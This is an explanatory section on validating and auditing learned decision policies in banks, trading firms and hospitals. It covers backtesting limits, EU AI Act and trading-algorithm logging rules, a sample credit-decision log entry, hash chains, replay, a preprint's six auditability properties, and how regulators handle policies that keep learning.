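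Firms can guard against overfitting by setting aside data from a later period and testing the final policy on it once. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions such "out-of-time" testing. The protection disappears if a developer sees a poor result, adjusts the policy and tests it on the same period again. A validator should therefore ask for a list of every version the team tested, as well as the final policy's results. Even when the period is used only once, the test covers a single stretch of history, and five years without a financial crisis give no information about how the policy would trade in one.

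The other problem is that a backtest assumes the policy's own orders do not affect prices. Suppose a policy buys 100,000 shares at a recorded price of €10.00 and sells them an hour later at €10.05. The backtest shows a profit of €5,000. In a real market, buying that many shares might raise the average purchase price to €10.03, and selling them might lower the average sale price to €10.02. The policy would then lose €1,000.

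This matters most for order execution, where the task is to sell a large block without pushing the price down. If the replayed prices never react to the policy's trades, a backtest would reward it for selling everything at the best recorded price instead of splitting the order. Market making has a similar problem, because the records don't show whether anyone would have accepted an offer that the firm never made, or how competitors would have changed their prices in response.

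Developers can add a model of how orders move prices, but then the result depends on that model, much as results from a simulated sepsis patient depend on assumptions about how the body responds to drugs. A policy in training will also tend to exploit any error in the model. For instance, if the model underestimates how long prices take to recover after a large sale, the policy may learn to send its orders too close together.

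A trading firm can test a policy live more easily than a hospital can, because it mostly risks its own money. It might start by letting the policy trade 1,000 shares at a time and comparing the actual prices with those the backtest predicted. But orders that small barely move the market, so a good result does not show that the policy can trade 100,000 at a time.

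## Audit trails, replay and control of changes

A validator's report covers one version of a policy, tested on the data available at the time. If a customer complains or a patient's family sues a year later, the bank or hospital has to establish which version made the disputed decision and what inputs it received. It can do this only if the system recorded both when it made the decision.

An outsider who does not trust the organisation, such as a court's expert, should be able to reconstruct the decision from this audit trail. That includes how the software processed the data before the network received them, and whether a fixed limit changed the result. The outsider should also be able to tell whether anyone altered the record afterwards.

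### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events that help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification". The logs must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

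The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit-limit or dosing policy could therefore record the time and result of each decision, but not the inputs or the policy version, and claim to have recorded the relevant events. The claim would be weak, because nobody could detect a substantial modification from such a log, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

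Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the online copy of *Article 19* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, under Article 26(6). Banks that are providers keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. All these duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed high-risk rules.

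Six months is a short time to keep logs for a policy that pursues long-run rewards. A bank that cut a customer's credit limit in March could delete the log in September, but the customer might not discover the effect on her finances until the following year. The bank should probably keep the log for longer, since the retention period has to suit the system's purpose. But data protection law limits how long the bank may hold personal data it no longer needs, so it should set the period in advance and record its reasons.

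### Records of trading algorithms

The Act's logging duties do not cover trading policies, but EU market rules specify in more detail what trading firms must record. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also contains the kill-switch rule, requires a firm to test an algorithm that executes orders before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must check for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading, using an environment separate from live trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must set limits in advance on prices, order sizes, positions and the number of trading venues.

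The firm must record the date and nature of every material change to the software, who made it and who approved it. Each year its risk managers write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires exchanges and other trading venues to keep a separate record, with one code for the person or algorithm behind each investment decision and another for whoever executed it. Venues also record when each order is placed, changed, cancelled or executed, and number these events so that investigators can put simultaneous ones in order. Authorities can use these records to rebuild the order book as it stood at any moment.

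If a policy learned to move prices by placing small orders and cancelling them, the venue's records would show the whole sequence, but not the policy's inputs or the gain it predicted. An investigator would need the firm's own log for those. She would also need to know which network weights were in use, because the algorithm's identification code would not distinguish between versions if the firm had kept the same code after retraining.

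In a February briefing, the EU's markets supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), said a modification is material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after retraining a machine learning component, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for national supervisors, but the underlying duties to test algorithms and record changes are law.

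### A log entry for one decision

None of these rules specifies a complete log entry for a learned policy. The table below shows a possible entry, with invented values, for the customer whose credit limit fell from 5,000 to 2,000. In this example, the policy is stochastic, so it assigns a probability to each action, and an employee reviews the result.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
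|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 March, 02:14:07 | Which data were current |
| Input as received | Balance 4,250; limit 5,000; last payment 24 February | Whether the bank had the right data |
| Input as processed | Balance 85% of limit, rescaled to 1.6; payment date rescaled to 0.9 | Whether the software changed or filled in any data |
| Policy version | Code identifying the weights, processing software and training settings | Which network ran, and which reward and discount factor produced it |
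| Action probabilities | Cut 0.62; keep 0.35; raise 0.03 | How strongly the policy favoured the cut |
| Random seed | Seed 20417, position 8,832, giving 0.41 | How chance affected the result |
| Chosen action | Cut to 2,000 | What the policy proposed |
| Active limits | No credit limit below 1,000; not triggered | Whether a fixed rule changed the proposal |
| Human override | None; employee 118 approved at 09:32 and gave a reason | Who was responsible |

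The bank needs both the raw and the processed input because networks rarely work with raw data. If the average customer's balance is 45% of her limit and the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, the software turns a balance of 85% into (85 − 45) ÷ 25 = 1.6. If a payment date is missing, the software may insert the average date. The processed input would then look like an ordinary customer's, and only the raw data would show that the date was missing.

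A random seed is a number from which software generates a fixed sequence of apparently random numbers. The log needs to include either the seed and the position in the sequence or the resulting number. In this case, the policy cuts the limit if the number is below 0.62, leaves it alone from 0.62 to 0.97, and raises it above that. The number was 0.41, so the policy cut the customer's limit, but with 0.70 she would have kept it. She might reasonably object to a random number deciding the outcome, but she couldn't find out that it had without that record.

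The stored probabilities also help with validation, because a bank can use them for importance sampling instead of estimating them, as long as employees do not override the policy.

The log should record the policy's proposed action separately from the action taken. If a doctor replaces a dangerous dose with a safe one and the hospital records only the safe dose, the log will make the policy look better than it is.

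Storage is rarely a good reason to leave these fields out. At 2 kilobytes per entry, monthly decisions for a million customers take up 2 gigabytes a month. A network with 5 million weights of 4 bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, so saving a new version every night adds only 7.3 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious concern, since the log contains a detailed financial or medical history.

### What a hash chain proves

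Someone may have edited this log before giving it to an outsider. A hash chain makes many such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code.

The bank starts with the hash of an agreed text, h₀. For each new entry, it joins the previous hash to the entry and hashes the two together:

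hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ∥ entryₜ)

H is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of text. The bank stores each hash beside its entry. An auditor later repeats the calculation from the start and compares her hashes with the stored ones. If an employee has changed the balance in entry 2 of 1,000, her hashes for that entry and the 998 after it will not match the stored ones.

Liu (2026) tested whether a checking program would detect a change to a decision log in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a single-author preprint about small networks that learned two toy control tasks. Liu copied a log of 100,000 decisions and changed one reward in the first record. The program rejected the copy at the first step.

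That test covered only a careless forger, because Liu deliberately left the later hashes unchanged. An employee with access to the whole log could change entry 2 and recalculate every hash from there on in well under a second, and the chain would look valid. To prevent this, the bank can send the latest hash to its external auditor every night. If someone later changed an earlier entry, the final hash would no longer match the auditor's copy. This check would also reveal whether someone had deleted the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

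A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the bank recorded the wrong balance, the entry will still pass the chain's checks. The chain also cannot reveal decisions that the system never logged. An auditor can look for those by comparing the number of logged changes with the number of credit limits that changed in the bank's accounts.

Deleting a customer's data once the retention period ends would also break the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only a hash in the chain. The data are hashed together with a random number, which makes them hard to guess from the hash. After deletion, the auditor can still verify the chain but can no longer check the decision about that customer.

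### What replay proves

Replay means running the stored version again on the stored input and comparing the result with the log. For the credit-limit cut, an auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Verify the hash chain and compare it with the hash that the external auditor holds.
2. Retrieve the policy version and check that its code matches the one in the entry.
3. Process the raw data with the stored software and compare the result with the logged input.
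4. Run the network and compare the action probabilities.
5. Use the stored seed and position to reproduce the choice.
6. Apply the limits and any override, and compare the outcome with the customer's account.

If every step of a replay matches, the recorded version produces the recorded action from the recorded input. An auditor who replays 10,000 decisions might find 40 mismatches, all from one server with old processing software. A version code in every entry helps engineers see which servers run different versions.

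A successful replay does not explain the action, or prove that it was a good one or that the recorded input was accurate. Replay also cannot establish whether the recorder was honest, as Liu points out. A dishonest bank could invent an entire log by running a network on false data, and every replay would match. If an outsider holds regular hashes of the log, the bank will find it harder to invent one after a complaint, but it can still falsify entries as it records them.

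Replay can also fail when no one has done anything wrong. Computers round numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders, which can change the last digits. If a probability comes out as 0.6199999 on one machine and 0.6200001 on another, the same random number, 0.6200000, will lead to different actions. Liu did not test replay on different hardware. A bank should record the hardware and software it used, and decide in advance how large a difference in the probabilities it will accept.

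Liu restarted the simulated tasks, repeated the recorded actions and compared the resulting states and rewards with the record. All of the roughly 2.9 million recorded steps matched exactly. A hospital can rerun its network, but it cannot repeat the treatment in this way because it cannot return a patient to an earlier state.

### Six properties of an auditable policy

Liu argues that auditability is six separate properties, and that a policy can have one without the others. If so, intact logs and successful replays are not enough for a bank to call its policy auditable. Liu trained eight networks to balance a pole on a cart and eight to swing up a two-part arm. Within each task, the networks differed only in their random training seed.

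Liu described the networks with simple rules extracted from their training records. The pole task has four measurements, and Liu sorted each into four bands, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible conditions. A condition became a rule if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. For example, if a network met a condition 100 times and pushed the cart right 80 times, the rule for that condition would be to push right.

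| Property | What Liu checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether hash chains and replays matched | Passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed record could be restored exactly | Passed on both tasks |
| Rule coverage | How often at least one network's rules applied | 98.3% of steps for the pole, 95.7% for the arm |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two networks chose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% for one pair on the pole task |
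| Composition quality | How well a policy built from all eight sets of rules performed | 206 out of 500 for the pole; −443 for the arm, where −500 is the lowest score |
| Value-model reliability | Whether separately estimated Q-values were good enough to choose actions | Failed on both tasks |

The most useful result for auditors is the gap between rules and behaviour. Liu measured the overlap between two sets of rules with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across the two sets. If two networks have 100 rules each and share 72, the index is 72 ÷ 128, or 0.56. The average across all 28 pairs of networks on the pole task was also 0.56.

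Liu then compared the actions of one pair of networks, whose index was 0.58. Their rules never conflicted on the 77 conditions they shared, but the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of 10,000 new states, half from each network's own runs. Guessing the most common action in each half would have been right 51.3% of the time.

This is partly because each network behaved very differently in states the other had reached. In the 5,000 states from one network's runs, that network chose its two actions about equally often, while the other chose the same action 4,994 times. The bands were also coarse, so two networks could follow the same rule on average within a band and still disagree about many of its states.

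The training records may also have contributed. During training, the networks picked actions partly at random, whereas the finished networks always took the action they rated highest. This difference mattered on the arm task, where the combined policy's score rose from −443 to −142 when Liu rebuilt the rules from the actions the networks rated highest. A bank that extracts rules from records of a period of random experimentation could likewise describe a policy it no longer uses.

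The 51.4% figure comes from a single pair of networks on a very simple task, so it can't tell us how often two credit or dosing policies would disagree. It does show that similar rules do not guarantee similar decisions. To find out whether a new version treats customers like the old one, a bank should run both on the same recent customers and count the decisions that differ.

### Policies that keep learning

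Comparing versions becomes routine work when a policy keeps learning after release. Such a policy may update every night from the previous day's data, while a frozen policy stays the same until the organisation replaces it.

| | Frozen policy | Policy updated every night |
|---|---|---|
| Versions to store for a year without a new release | 1 | 365 |
| Finding the version behind a decision | Release dates are usually enough | Each log entry needs a version code |
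| Validation | Covers the version in use | Covers yesterday's version, unless the bank tests every update |
| "We would have kept your limit at a balance below 70%" | True of future decisions too, if the other data stay the same | May stop being true tomorrow |
| Response to changing conditions | Gradually goes out of date | Adapts, but can also learn from a night of faulty data |

The time of a decision may not show which version of the policy made it. If the bank starts an update at 02:00 and spends half an hour installing it on one server after another, either version could have cut the customer's limit at 02:14, the time recorded in the log.

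ESMA also warns that small updates can add up to a large change that nobody tests. Suppose the policy cuts limits when the balance exceeds 70%, and each nightly update lowers this threshold by 0.1 percentage points. If the bank investigates only when the threshold moves by more than half a point in one night, it will never investigate, even though the threshold will fall to 60% after 100 nights. The bank should therefore compare each update with both the previous night's version and the last version it fully validated.

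A policy that learns from its own decisions may also stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. Liu tested an extreme version of this by feeding the extracted rules back into training and blocking any action that broke them. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps where blocking left only one possible action. No rule was withdrawn in any of the eight runs, because the networks could no longer try the alternatives. Similarly, if a bank's policy cuts the limit of every customer with a high balance, the next night's data won't show what happens when such customers keep their limits, so a nightly update could make the policy more consistent without making it more accurate.

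Separating training from release seems safer for most banks and hospitals. They can train a new version of a policy every night but keep using the approved one, and release a replacement each month after testing it. The policy in use adapts more slowly, but they have only 12 versions a year to validate instead of 365. This also suits trading firms, which would otherwise need someone to approve a substantial update every night.

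### Changes that regulators allow in advance

The AI Act requires a provider to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements, after a substantial modification but not after every update. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or that changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The Act's preamble treats the "significant change" that brings an older system under the Act as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

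Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A bank that develops its own credit-limit policy could describe monthly retraining on new repayment data, with the same inputs, actions and reward, and these updates would not normally be substantial modifications. If the bank also let the policy set interest rates, it would probably be changing the system's purpose. A change to the reward is harder to classify. The inputs and actions stay the same, but in the insulin example, a smaller penalty for dangerous lows was enough to change the dose. Unless the provider had planned and tested that change, it would be hard to argue that the system still performed as assessed.

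A hospital or bank that buys a system and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It should therefore check which kinds of retraining the supplier's documentation allows before it retrains the policy on its own records.

In the United States, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan when it authorises a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they create. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For a policy that recommends insulin doses, the plan might allow retraining every three months on records from the same kinds of patients. It could require each new version to keep patients' blood glucose in the target range at least as often as the old one, without more episodes of dangerously low glucose,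 and to meet the same standard among patients with kidney disease. The plan would not cover adding a second drug.

These plans suit predictive models better than policies, because off-policy evaluation is an uncertain test of each retrained version and running a new clinical trial every three months is unrealistic.

A plan for a policy could instead limit how far each update departs from a version clinicians have already tested. The manufacturer might run both versions on 10,000 stored cases and release the new one only if at most 200 recommendations differ and doctors have reviewed each difference. If the manufacturer always compares new versions with the one from the trial, small changes cannot accumulate unnoticed. But the policy can then improve only slightly before it needs another trial.
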